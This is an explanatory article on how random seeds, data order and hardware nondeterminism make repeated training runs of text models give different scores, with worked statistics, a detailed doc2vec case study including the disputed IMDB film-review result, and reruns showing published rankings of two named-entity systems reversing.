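# Best-of-k and average scores: how run-to-run randomness affects comparisons of text models

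## What varies between runs, and the terms needed to describe it

Best-of-k and average scores are two ways to summarise a text model's performance when repeated runs of the same procedure give different results. A text model is a computer program that learns from examples to perform a task with written language, such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, marking the names in a news story or answering a question. Training the program uses random numbers, and running it afterwards often does too. A research team that trains the same model ten times on the same data will therefore usually get ten different scores. The team can publish one of these scores, their average, or the highest, which is the best-of-k score with k equal to ten. This choice can change the outcome of a comparison, because the method with the highest average may not have the highest best score.

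### Training, development and test data

Nearly all current text models are neural networks, which are long chains of additions and multiplications whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The most common kind today, the language model, takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, say such models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

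Training sets the network's weights, starting from arbitrary values. The program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are poor. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Pretraining does this over a very large body of text, where the right answer is the actual next word. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller collection for a particular purpose.

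A network can do very well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so researchers train on one part of their data, the training set, and measure on another, the test set, which they keep out of training. They also hold back a development set (many papers call it a validation set), which is labelled data for choosing among settings, stopping points, and trained models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, explain why the test set should not also be used for these choices. Anyone who tests repeatedly and keeps the changes that seem to help ends up tuning the model to the peculiarities of one test set. They advise using the test set once, or a very few times, when the model is ready.

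The test ends in a score. Often this is accuracy, the percentage of test items the model gets right.

### Runs, seeds, methods and trained models

A run is one complete execution of a training or answering procedure, ending in one score. Most of the random choices in a run come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same generator always produces the same stream from the same seed.

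A run can have several random number generators, and "the seed" is shorthand for all their seeds. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on linking time-series data with language, used a base seed of 42 for the generators in Python and in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Each parallel training process added its own number to that base, and the component that distributed the data in one stage of training used seed 0.

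A method is the whole training procedure: the network architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights) and the data handling. A trained model is the set of weights that one run of a method produces. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish the two, calling a method a "learning approach", because researchers often show that one trained model beats another on the test set and conclude that its method is better. Another seed would have produced a different trained model, and perhaps a different winner.

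A method's score distribution is the spread of scores it would produce over all its possible runs. A team sees only a few draws from this distribution, so *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a published score as one realisation of a random variable.

Two draws from the same score distribution can be far apart. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration three times. The seed controlled the starting values of the small add-on weights being trained and the order of the data; everything else stayed the same, including the test questions. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the weak run, 41 per cent of the answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, against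 10 and 3 per cent in the others, so part of the variation was in how often the model answered in the requested form. Other properties changed little; the typical length of the model's reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words. A method has a separate score distribution for each measure, and the distribution can be wide for accuracy but narrow for something else.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also separate this spread from the error bar that papers usually quote. On a test of about 1,000 questions, a score is uncertain by roughly 3.4 points either way because the questions are only a sample of those that could have been asked. That figure applies to one trained model and doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again. For this reason, *Decoupling Perception from Description*, which trained each configuration once, warns that its confidence intervals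 do not cover variation across training runs.

### Where the randomness comes in

- Starting weights: before the first training step, the program fills the network, or the new part of it, with random numbers.
- Order of the data: the program shuffles the training examples, which decides which of them share a batch and which come late.
- Sampling inside the training objective: some methods make random draws in computing the loss itself, for instance by hiding randomly chosen words for the network to fill in (doc2vec, an older method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has random steps of its own).
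- Dropout: many training procedures switch off a random subset of the network's units at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them.
- Timing of parallel threads: a processor that splits a sum among many threads adds the pieces in whatever order they finish, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.
- Choice of words: a language model that writes an answer usually picks each next word by a random draw.

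The last of these sources arises even without training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that, given the text "So long and thanks for", assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program generates a random number between 0 and 1. In one simple scheme, it picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. The model then computes new probabilities from the text with the chosen word added, so one different draw early on can lead to a different answer. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, removes this source. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it, so the gap between their runs came from training.

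Timing can also change a run's results, and no seed controls it. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 when it adds the last two first. Warden (2022), in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, explains that the time each processor core takes depends on chance factors such as the contents of its memory cache, so the order of operations changes between training runs with identical inputs. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the same seed gives the same series of random numbers in the same environment, but results are not guaranteed to match across software releases, platforms or types of processor. Users can force many operations to run in a fixed order, though this usually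 makes them slower.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that training runs on an ordinary processor matched exactly when every random choice was fixed. On graphics processors, which do most training, the weights of two runs with the same fixed choices diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models gave noticeably different predictions.

### How much each source contributes

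Rounding errors alone can make scores vary about as much as a new set of starting weights does. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 models for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed, and also tested sources in combination. On a small image classifier with about 90 per cent accuracy, the spread of the scores (their standard deviation, defined below) was between 0.21 and 0.26 points in every case, including when only low-level rounding varied. They found the same pattern in a small language model.

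They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the altered classifier had 41.27 per cent accuracy and the original had 30.85. Both ended near 90, but over many repetitions this tiny change produced almost as much spread as all the other sources combined. Training amplifies small differences, so anything that alters the weights even slightly seems to produce most of the variation.

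Later work on larger models largely agrees. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.0105. These estimates are rough, with only five models per condition, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators, whose training objective includes random noise. That noise alone produced 77 per cent of the full standard deviation, starting weights alone 67 per cent, and data order alone 51 per cent. The corresponding variances add up to about 130 per cent of the full variance. So a team that varies only the starting weights sees much of the spread but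 misses some.

In at least one case, though, repeating a run with the same seed changed the score much less than changing the seed did. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to adjust the prompts of a language model whose weights stay frozen. Repeating a run with the same seed moved its average over five datasets by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across three data seeds was 0.0054. Perhaps small differences in execution grow less when training is short and only a small component is trained. But this is a single repeat, and even if timing and other accidents of execution mattered as much as the seed, a gap that small would occur about one time in ten under a normal distribution.

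Scores also vary within a single run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the program saves during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, so stopping a little earlier would have changed the result. To measure the effect of the seed alone, they trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the averages of each model's last checkpoints. Benchmarks (standard tests) whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds. Teams that can afford only one large run can therefore use the variation between checkpoints as a substitute for the variation between seeds, which they cannot measure.

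It is less clear whether larger models avoid this problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests that size may help in pretraining, but the 7.7-point gap reported by Kirouane and Petrocheilos arose in fine-tuning a large model.

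Some comparisons change little from run to run. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn a grammatical construction, the researchers trained models with three random seeds and scored each model's learning from 0 to 1. The median gap between the highest and lowest seeds was 0.020 across more than 3,000 conditions, although in a tenth of them the gap was 0.160 or more.

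### Two invented methods

The figures below are made-up scores, in per cent, for ten runs each of two methods, A and B, sorted from lowest to highest.

| Method | Scores of ten runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.9, 89.0, 89.1, 89.1, 89.2, 89.2, 89.3, 89.3, 89.4, 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 89.5 |
| B | 87.4, 87.9, 88.3, 88.6, 88.8, 89.0, 89.2, 89.5, 89.9, 90.4 | 88.9 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 90.4 |

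A wins on the average by 0.3 points. B wins on the best run by 0.9.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. With scores x₁ to xₖ and mean m, it is

s = √( [ (x₁ − m)² + … + (xₖ − m)² ] / (k − 1) ).

For A, the squared distances add up to 0.30, and dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives 0.18. For B, they add up to 7.42, which gives 0.91. The divisor is 9 rather than 10 because the mean is calculated from the same ten scores, so it is a little closer to them than the true mean would be.

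The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. Here the estimate is the mean of ten runs, and the true value is the mean over all possible runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, s/√k, so it is 0.18/3.16 = 0.06 for A and 0.91/3.16 = 0.29 for B. Confusing the standard error with the standard deviation makes results look more or less certain than they are. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that its error bars are standard deviations across three training seeds; standard errors from the same runs would be shorter by a factor of 1.7.

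The standard deviation is a property of the method, so more runs estimate it more precisely but do not systematically shrink it. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7, so the true value could be much larger than their estimate. Assuming normally distributed scores, the same calculation on the ten runs here gives intervals of 0.13 to 0.33 for A and 0.62 to 1.66 for B. These intervals do not overlap, so B varies more from run to run.

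The ranking by mean is less certain, because B's standard error is about as large as the gap between the two means, and another ten runs of each could plausibly put B ahead. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve that error. The best score, however, tends to keep rising as runs are added, and B's can rise further than A's because B's scores are more spread out.

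## How doc2vec's random steps change its vectors and scores

Doc2vec turns a text of any length into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that other programs can take as input. For instance, a classifier can learn from these vectors to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced the method as "Paragraph Vector" in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, and the name doc2vec spread through gensim, a Python library for training it. The method has most of the sources of randomness described above and a few of its own. One of its published scores, on film reviews, led to a dispute that at first looks like a case of a lucky run.

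### Two forms of doc2vec

Doc2vec extends word2vec, an earlier method that gives every word a vector and trains the vectors to predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "powerful" is close to "strong" and far from "Paris". In doc2vec, Le and Mikolov also gave each document a vector and trained it on the same kind of prediction.

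In doc2vec's distributed memory (DM) form, the program moves a window along the text. It averages the document's vector with the vectors of the words in the window, or joins them end to end, and uses the result to predict another word. All the windows in a document share its vector, so the vector comes to hold what the neighbouring words leave out, such as the topic. In the distributed bag of words (DBOW) form, the program uses only the document vector to predict words from the document, ignoring their order. Le and Mikolov found that DM alone usually works well but strongly recommended using both. For film reviews, they trained a vector of 400 numbers with each form and joined the two.

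Computing an exact probability for the right word would mean scoring the whole vocabulary at every step. Le and Mikolov avoided this with hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary as a binary tree, so that the program only has to score a short series of branches. Gensim's default is negative sampling, which compares the right word with a few words drawn at random. Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, set out the objective. For one document and one of its words, training tries to raise

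J = log σ(u · d) + log σ(−u₁ · d) + … + log σ(−uₙ · d).

- d is the document's vector. In DM, the combination of d with the window's word vectors takes its place.
- u is the output vector of the word that really occurs in the text. Each word has an output vector for its role as a target, separate from the vector it has as an input.
- u₁ to uₙ are the output vectors of n "noise" words. Lau and Baldwin used five. (Papers usually call this number k, which here stands for the number of runs.)
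- The dot multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The total is large when the vectors point the same way.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The program draws the noise words from a fixed distribution. *Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020), a master's thesis on how much word vectors change between runs, gives each word's probability as proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. A word 10,000 times as common as another therefore turns up only 1,000 times as often. J is high when the document's vector points towards the output vector of the real word and away from those of the noise words.

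### One update, and where chance enters

| Step | What the program does | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills the vectors with starting numbers | All the starting values |
| 2 | Takes the next document | The order, if the user shuffles the documents |
| 3 | Skips some occurrences of common words | Which occurrences it skips |
| 4 | Sets the width of the window (where the form uses one) | The width |
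| 5 | Draws n noise words | Which words |
| 6 | Adjusts the vectors | None |

In step 3, the program skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of about 0.00001, according to Rettenmeier. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences, and one that makes up 0.01 per cent loses 68 per cent. Because the skipping is random, two passes over the same review train on different words. Lau and Baldwin found that a poor choice of t hurt their results considerably, and thought t might be the most important setting.

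Shortening the windows in step 4 gives nearer words more weight with little computation. If the program draws each width from 1 to 5 equally often, it always includes the adjacent word and includes the fifth word away one time in five.

Step 6 follows from the objective. The program computes an error of 1 − σ(u · d) for the real word and −σ(uᵢ · d) for each noise word. It then multiplies each word's output vector by that word's error and by the learning rate, a small number that shrinks during training, and adds the results to d. It also adds d to each output vector, multiplied by that word's error and the learning rate.

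The random draw of a single noise word can change the direction in which a document's vector moves. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, training is partway through, and each update uses one noise word and a learning rate of 0.025. The document's vector is (0.20, −0.10) and the real word, "funny", has the output vector (0.50, 0.40). Their product is 0.06, σ of that is 0.515, and the error is 0.485. If the program draws the noise word "table", with output vector (−0.30, 0.60), the error for that word is −0.470 and the document's vector moves to (0.2096, −0.1022), almost entirely along its first coordinate. If it draws "river", with output vector (0.40, −0.50), the document's vector moves to (0.2007, −0.0885), almost entirely along its second. A 200-word review goes through up to 4,000 such updates in 20 passes, and these also change output vectors, which then affect every other review.

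The remaining randomness comes from the computer. RARE Technologies, the company behind gensim, explains that the library puts batches of sentences (100 by default) in a queue, and several threads take them from it. Which thread finishes first depends on timing, so the order of the batches can change from run to run. This disturbs training more than the rounding differences described earlier because it changes the order of the training examples.

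Python adds another source of randomness, which users can easily miss. In *Randomness in Doc2Vec*, a discussion on gensim's mailing list, Smith (2016) posted a script that trained doc2vec on a single four-word sentence, using one thread and fixed seeds for Python, its numerical library and doc2vec. The vectors still differed each time the script ran. Gordon Mohr, a gensim maintainer, trained the model twice in one session and got identical vectors. After he restarted Python, the vectors were different from before, but the two runs again matched each other. Mohr suspected string hashing, in which Python computes a number from a word's letters to decide where to store the word in a table. Recent versions change this computation at every launch to defend against a type of attack. The program may then list its vocabulary in a different order, so the same random numbers pick out different words.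 The differences disappeared when Smith fixed the hash seed with the environment setting PYTHONHASHSEED.

### A new text needs its own small training run

After training, doc2vec has vectors only for the documents it trained on. To make one for a new text, the program gives the text a starting vector and trains it while keeping all other weights fixed. Gensim's *Recipes & FAQ* calls this "just a constrained form of training". As in the original training, the program randomly skips common words and draws noise words, so two calls on the same text return different vectors.

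The inferred vectors should still be close to each other, because J is dome-shaped when only d can move. Each term is the logarithm of σ applied to a weighted sum of d's coordinates, and any sum of such terms curves downwards. There are no separate peaks where the vector could get stuck, so different starting points lead towards the same peak. Two inferred vectors differ mostly because the program stopped early and drew different noise words. Full training moves all the vectors at once, so it has no single peak of this kind.

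Gensim suggests more passes if inferred vectors vary too much, and Lau and Baldwin got good results with 500 to 1,000 passes and a small learning rate. The default in 2018 was five passes. Very short texts are harder to handle because only a few words move the vector away from its starting point. Gensim also warns against supplying a sentence as one string instead of a list of words, which produces a vector for a series of single letters.

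In another mailing-list thread, *gensim.models.doc2vec.Doc2Vec.infer_vector produces different vectors for the same input*, Lima (2018) checked how much this matters on 100,000 film reviews. Lima inferred a new vector for each review and looked up the nearest vector stored from the original training. That vector belonged to the same review in 98.5 per cent of cases for DBOW, 98.4 per cent for DM with joined vectors and 94.3 per cent for DM with averaged vectors.

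An example in gensim's tutorial notebook *doc2vec IMDB.ipynb* suggests why averaged DM did worse. In a run from July 2017, the user picked a review at random and compared its newly inferred vector with all the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For DBOW, the review's own stored vector scored 0.93 and the next nearest 0.63. For averaged DM, the scores were 0.79 and 0.72, so a little noise could have put another review first. Lima's matches show that inference is consistent enough to recognise a review, but not how much a classifier's score would change.

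### The case against forcing identical results

A user can remove nearly all of this variation by training with one thread and fixing both the doc2vec seed and Python's hash seed. Gensim's maintainers advise against this. One thread is much slower than several, and they say forced repeatability hides how approximate the method is, so results may come to depend on the luck of one particular setup. They would rather users accept small differences and treat large ones as a sign of too little data, badly chosen settings or a weak test.

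Mohr gave Smith the same advice about scores, writing that someone who needs exact repeatability in an evaluation may be measuring "lucky seedings" instead of "usual performance". A fixed seed makes a score repeatable, but the score is still a single draw from the method's score distribution. Rettenmeier similarly argues that replacing the random steps in word vector methods with fixed ones would swap a random distortion for a permanent one and create "a false sense of reliability".

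Smith wanted identical vectors to check that rewritten code still did the same thing, and a fixed seed is the right tool for that. The maintainers' advice is harder to apply to evaluation, because they don't give a figure for how much variation is too much. A user who sees accuracy move by half a point between runs can't tell from the FAQ whether something is wrong.

### Moved vectors, changed neighbours and changed scores

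Two runs of doc2vec can produce different numbers for the same document and still be equally good. If every vector in a model is multiplied by the same rotation matrix A, each product becomes (uA) · (dA) = u A Aᵀ dᵀ = u · d, because A Aᵀ is the identity matrix. Every product stays the same, so J does too. Since J is the same for every orientation, the random start helps determine which one a run ends up with. Rettenmeier shows that cosine similarities also survive rotation. In 128 runs of word2vec on English Wikipedia, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" pointed in new directions each time, but the similarity between them was 0.681, 0.684 and 0.678 in the first three runs and 0.684 in the last.

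Because doc2vec's vectors can rotate from one run to the next, comparing a document's vector from one run with another document's vector from a different run is meaningless. The rotation does not harm programs that use vectors from only one run, such as a classifier trained on them.

Rotating all the vectors together also does not change a word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. If a word's neighbours change between runs, more than the orientation of the vectors has changed. Several studies have measured these changes, but only for word vectors, not document vectors.

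Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define stability as the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They trained word2vec three times on a small corpus of about 28,000 sentences from *New York Times* arts articles, changing only the random start. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists of neighbours for "international", and two lists shared four of their ten words on average. In a larger experiment with 2,521 words, seven collections of text and three methods, word2vec was clearly less stable than GloVe, which fits vectors to a table of how often words occur together.

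Word vectors seem to vary less between runs when the corpus is large. Rettenmeier compared two word2vec runs on English Wikipedia, which has about 4.5 billion words, and found that they shared eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "momentum", a single word chosen as an illustration.

In *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021) trained five models per setting on corpora of 41 to 49 million words each, drawn from encyclopaedia articles, news, song lyrics and parliamentary proceedings. After 30 passes, two word2vec models or two GloVe models shared fewer than 60 per cent of neighbours, while two fastText models shared around 90 per cent. FastText builds a word's vector from vectors for its letter sequences. More passes made word2vec more stable but, beyond about five, made GloVe less stable.

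In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) separated the effect of random steps from the effect of the documents. They trained 50 models per setting, with four methods, on six collections: opinions from two US federal appeals courts, two newspaper sections and two Reddit forums. In one setting, every model saw the same documents in the same order, and in another, the order was random. In the third, called bootstrap, they sampled documents with replacement to make a new collection of the same size for each model, so some documents were repeated and others left out.

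For all four methods, results varied most in the bootstrap setting, where two top-ten lists sometimes had no word in common. In the opinions of the Ninth Circuit, the court for the western states, the neighbours of "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one word2vec model and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. Those two models differed in their documents as well as their random draws, so the contrast overstates how much a new seed alone would change the neighbours. Bootstrap variation is the right measure for a historian who treats the collection as a sample of what the judges might have written, and the paper recommends that such users average similarities over many bootstrap models.

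Changes in the neighbours don't necessarily change a task score. In an extreme example from the 2017 notebook, the nearest neighbours of "thrilled" in the DBOW model were "ifans'", "shay" and "crappers", whereas DM gave "pleased" and "excited". Gensim's DBOW doesn't train input word vectors unless the user asks for them, so they keep their random starting values. The DBOW model's document vectors still did far better than DM's at sorting film reviews.

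Wendlandt and colleagues tested the link between stability and scores on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. When the tagger could not alter its word vectors, its accuracy on the development set was 85.0 per cent, and its errors were more clearly related to stability. When it could alter them, accuracy was 95.5 per cent, and training moved the vectors of unstable words the most, which seems to have partly compensated for their instability.

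Some scores do change from run to run, and Rettenmeier has the best data on this, with more than 10,000 trained models. The thesis covers Wikipedia in seven languages and trains every method at least 128 times in each setting. The test was word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". These are the results over 128 runs on shuffled documents:

| Method and language | Words in corpus (millions) | Mean score | Standard deviation | Best run |
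|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Finnish | 155 | 42.84 | 1.33 | 47.71 |
| fastText, Czech | 225 | 62.90 | 0.55 | 64.36 |
| word2vec, Czech | 225 | 48.57 | 0.50 | 49.80 |
| fastText, English | 4,501 | 74.21 | 0.21 | 74.83 |
| word2vec, English | 4,501 | 71.89 | 0.20 | 72.35 |

The Finnish scores ranged from 38.6 to either 47.40 or 47.71 (the thesis gives both figures). Publishing only the best Finnish run would have overstated the method's typical score by more than four points. In English, the worst fastText run scored 73.74, still above the best word2vec run, so fastText would have scored higher whichever runs were compared.

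Borah and colleagues found fastText's neighbours far more stable than word2vec's, but in the table the two methods' scores vary by almost the same amount. This suggests that a stable list of neighbours is poor evidence for a stable score, though it isn't a clean test because the corpora and the variants of word2vec differ.

Borah and colleagues also ran a test that measures stereotypes in word vectors by comparing how close two groups of words are to words such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". A score of zero means no difference between the groups. They trained three sets of vectors per method and reported the highest and lowest scores. For flowers against insects, fastText scored 1.17 and 1.15, and word2vec 0.93 and 0.79. For young people's names against old people's names, word2vec scored 0.06 and −0.04, so the sign of the result depended on the seed.

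### The disputed film-review score

Lima's 100,000 reviews come from the IMDB dataset, a standard benchmark. It has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. Half of the labelled reviews are favourable and half are unfavourable. Le and Mikolov reported an error of 7.42 per cent on this dataset, or 92.58 per cent accuracy. The best earlier result was 91.22 per cent accuracy, from a classifier using counts of words and word pairs.

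Lau and Baldwin note that other researchers, including Mikolov, struggled to reproduce this figure. In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014), Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues got 89.3 per cent from their own implementation. To try to match the earlier result, they followed a suggestion from Quoc Le, the other author of the original paper, and replaced negative sampling with hierarchical softmax. They report in a footnote that this gave 92.6 per cent, but only when the training and test data were not shuffled, so they consider the result invalid.

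They don't explain what went wrong, but the order of the data may be the cause. The gensim notebook, following an example script by Mikolov, assembles a file that starts with the 25,000 labelled training reviews, 12,500 favourable and then 12,500 unfavourable, followed by the test reviews in the same order. The script trains on all the reviews together, including the text of the test reviews. Lau and Baldwin defend this practice because doc2vec doesn't use the labels, but in a sorted file a review's position depends on its label. As the program trains on thousands of favourable reviews in a row, it adjusts the shared output vectors to fit them, and it fits each document vector to the output vectors' current values. The vectors of favourable reviews may then share features that reflect when the program trained on them, and a classifier could learn to use those features.

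The difference between 89.3 and 92.6 per cent is about 825 reviews out of 25,000. Mesnil and colleagues found that this gap depended on the order of the data. If a lucky seed had caused it, some shuffled runs would have reached the higher figure and some unshuffled runs would have missed it. A seed couldn't have produced the unshuffled order by accident either, because no random shuffle would put all the favourable reviews together. The choice of classifier doesn't explain the gap either. Le and Mikolov used a small neural network, which they found better than a linear classifier, but Mesnil and colleagues reached 92.6 per cent on the unshuffled data with a linear one.

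The fault was in the protocol, the researchers' rules for preparing and testing the data. Averaging scores over many seeds, the usual remedy for lucky ones, would not have caught it, because the average of 100 models trained on the sorted file would have been a precise estimate of an invalid score.

The evidence is limited to one footnote, which doesn't include the number of runs behind either figure. It shows a way to reproduce the 2014 score but doesn't prove that Le and Mikolov got theirs that way. The 2017 notebook provides some independent support. It shuffles the reviews before every pass, and its error on the full test set ended at about 10.2 per cent, close to Mesnil and colleagues' 10.7 and far from 7.42.

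### The lowest error over twenty passes

The notebook has a selection problem of its own. It trains DBOW and two versions of DM for 20 passes and also tests two pairings, in which it joins the DBOW vector to a DM vector. After each pass it measures the error on all 25,000 test reviews, using the vectors stored during training. After passes 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 it also infers fresh vectors for a random tenth of the test set, which is 2,500 reviews, and measures the error on those. At the end it prints the lowest error that each kind of vector ever reached, sorted from best to worst. These are the first six entries, with the error at the last pass added:

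| Vectors | Test reviews | Lowest error (%) | Error at pass 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBOW with joined DM, inferred | 2,500 | 9.84 | 10.36 |
| DBOW, inferred | 2,500 | 10.16 | 11.16 |
| DBOW with averaged DM, stored | 25,000 | 10.23 | 10.26 |
| DBOW with joined DM, stored | 25,000 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| DBOW, stored | 25,000 | 10.31 | 10.34 |
| DBOW with averaged DM, inferred | 2,500 | 10.84 | 11.28 |

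The top two entries were both measured on 2,500 reviews. At an error rate near 10 per cent, the standard error from the choice of reviews is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,500), or 0.6 points. On 25,000 reviews it is 0.19 points.

Each measured error is the true error plus some noise, and the lowest of several measurements is likely to be one where the noise was negative. The larger the noise, the further the minimum tends to fall below the true error, so ranking methods by their minima favours those with noisy measurements, even if they are no better than the rest. For the pairing that came first, the last three measurements were 10.92, 9.84 and 10.36 per cent, which average 10.4. The lowest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, or about half a point here. A model whose true error was 10.4 per cent throughout would therefore show a minimum near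 9.9, almost exactly the figure the notebook printed.

The measurements on all 25,000 reviews left much less room for this, even though there were 20 of them and only five on the smaller samples. The 20 measurements are less noisy, and because they all use the same reviews, their successive errors are correlated. From pass 16 to pass 20, the error for the stored vectors of the same pairing stayed between 10.24 and 10.27 per cent.

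The notebook's conclusion is that its best error rates are just under 10 per cent. That rests on 246 mistakes in a single sample of 2,500 reviews, and five more mistakes would have put the figure above 10. On the full test set, no pass of any model got below 10.2. The winning entry also uses DM with joined vectors, and Mohr told Lima in 2018 that there were no well-reproduced examples of that version doing much better than the simpler ones. Even with larger samples, choosing a pass by its test error would break the rule against using the test set for such decisions. Some of the labelled training reviews could have been held back for this instead.

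The notebook's finding that DBOW beats DM looks much safer. DBOW alone had a lowest error of 10.3 per cent on the full test set, against 15.3 for averaged DM and 17.6 for joined DM, and selection among passes cannot explain gaps of five points or more. This contradicts Le and Mikolov's preference for DM. Lau and Baldwin also favoured DBOW, which did at least as well as DM at finding duplicate questions in 9 of 12 web forums, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each forum's test contained on average only 22 true duplicates, so a score near 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) is uncertain by roughly 0.03, and the gap was no larger than that in 8 of the 12 forums.

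### How much doc2vec's scores vary between seeds

There is little direct evidence on this. Lau and Baldwin, Mesnil and colleagues, and the notebook each give one number per setting. Lima's test compares vectors with each other, and the four stability studies trained only word vectors.

Rettenmeier's standard deviations, between 0.2 and 1.3 points for the runs in the table above, are the nearest substitute, but they may not carry over. The analogy test uses the vectors as they are, while a classifier is trained on the vectors it gets, which should reduce the variation. But 100,000 film reviews are a small collection compared with most of these Wikipedias, and small collections gave the least stable vectors, which could increase it. The published figures don't show which effect is stronger.

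For now, a difference like the 0.1 points between DBOW alone and DBOW with joined DM, or 24 reviews at the last pass, could easily be due to the seed. The 2017 run took 52 minutes on an ordinary four-core computer, so measuring the spread over 20 runs with different seeds would have taken less than a day.

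## What a single run can show

Many papers train each method once, compare the two test scores and declare a winner. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The researchers train methods A and B once each, which gives them two trained models, A₁ and B₁.
2. A₁ scores higher than B₁ on the test set.
3. A significance test finds the gap too large to be an accident of which items are in the test set.
4. So A₁ would probably beat B₁ on new text of the same kind.
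5. So method A is better than method B.

The first four steps are sound, but the fifth does not follow from them. The usual significance test is the bootstrap, which resamples the test items, as Antoniak and Mimno resampled documents. It does this thousands of times and records how much the gap between A₁ and B₁ varies. Researchers call a gap significant (p < 0.05) if two equally good models would show one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Because A₁ and B₁ stay the same throughout, the test accounts for the choice of test items but not the choice of seed. There may be thousands of test items, but each method has only one seed.

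Experienced researchers also take the fifth step. Reimers and Gurevych cite the organisers of a 2017 sentence-similarity competition, who concluded that the winning team's model was "the best overall system".

### Two systems that changed places

In 2016 two teams published neural networks that mark the names of people, places and organisations in news stories. The usual score for this task, F1, combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the system found. Lample and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.94. Ma and Hovy reported 91.21 and concluded that their system was a significant improvement.

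Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, ran both teams' code again many times, changing only the seed.

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The ranking reversed, and Lample and colleagues' system had the higher median and varied less. The two ranges still overlapped almost completely. If the scores were normally distributed, comparing one run of each system would favour the weaker one nearly 30% of the time.

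Ma and Hovy's published score is higher than the scores of all 86 reruns. They may have had a lucky seed, picked the best of several runs, or used slightly different software, but the scores alone can't show which.

In the same paper, Reimers and Gurevych found this problem in other systems too. They trained 1,830 network configurations across five tasks, each twice with different seeds. The median gap between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, the two runs scored 82.5 and 74.3.

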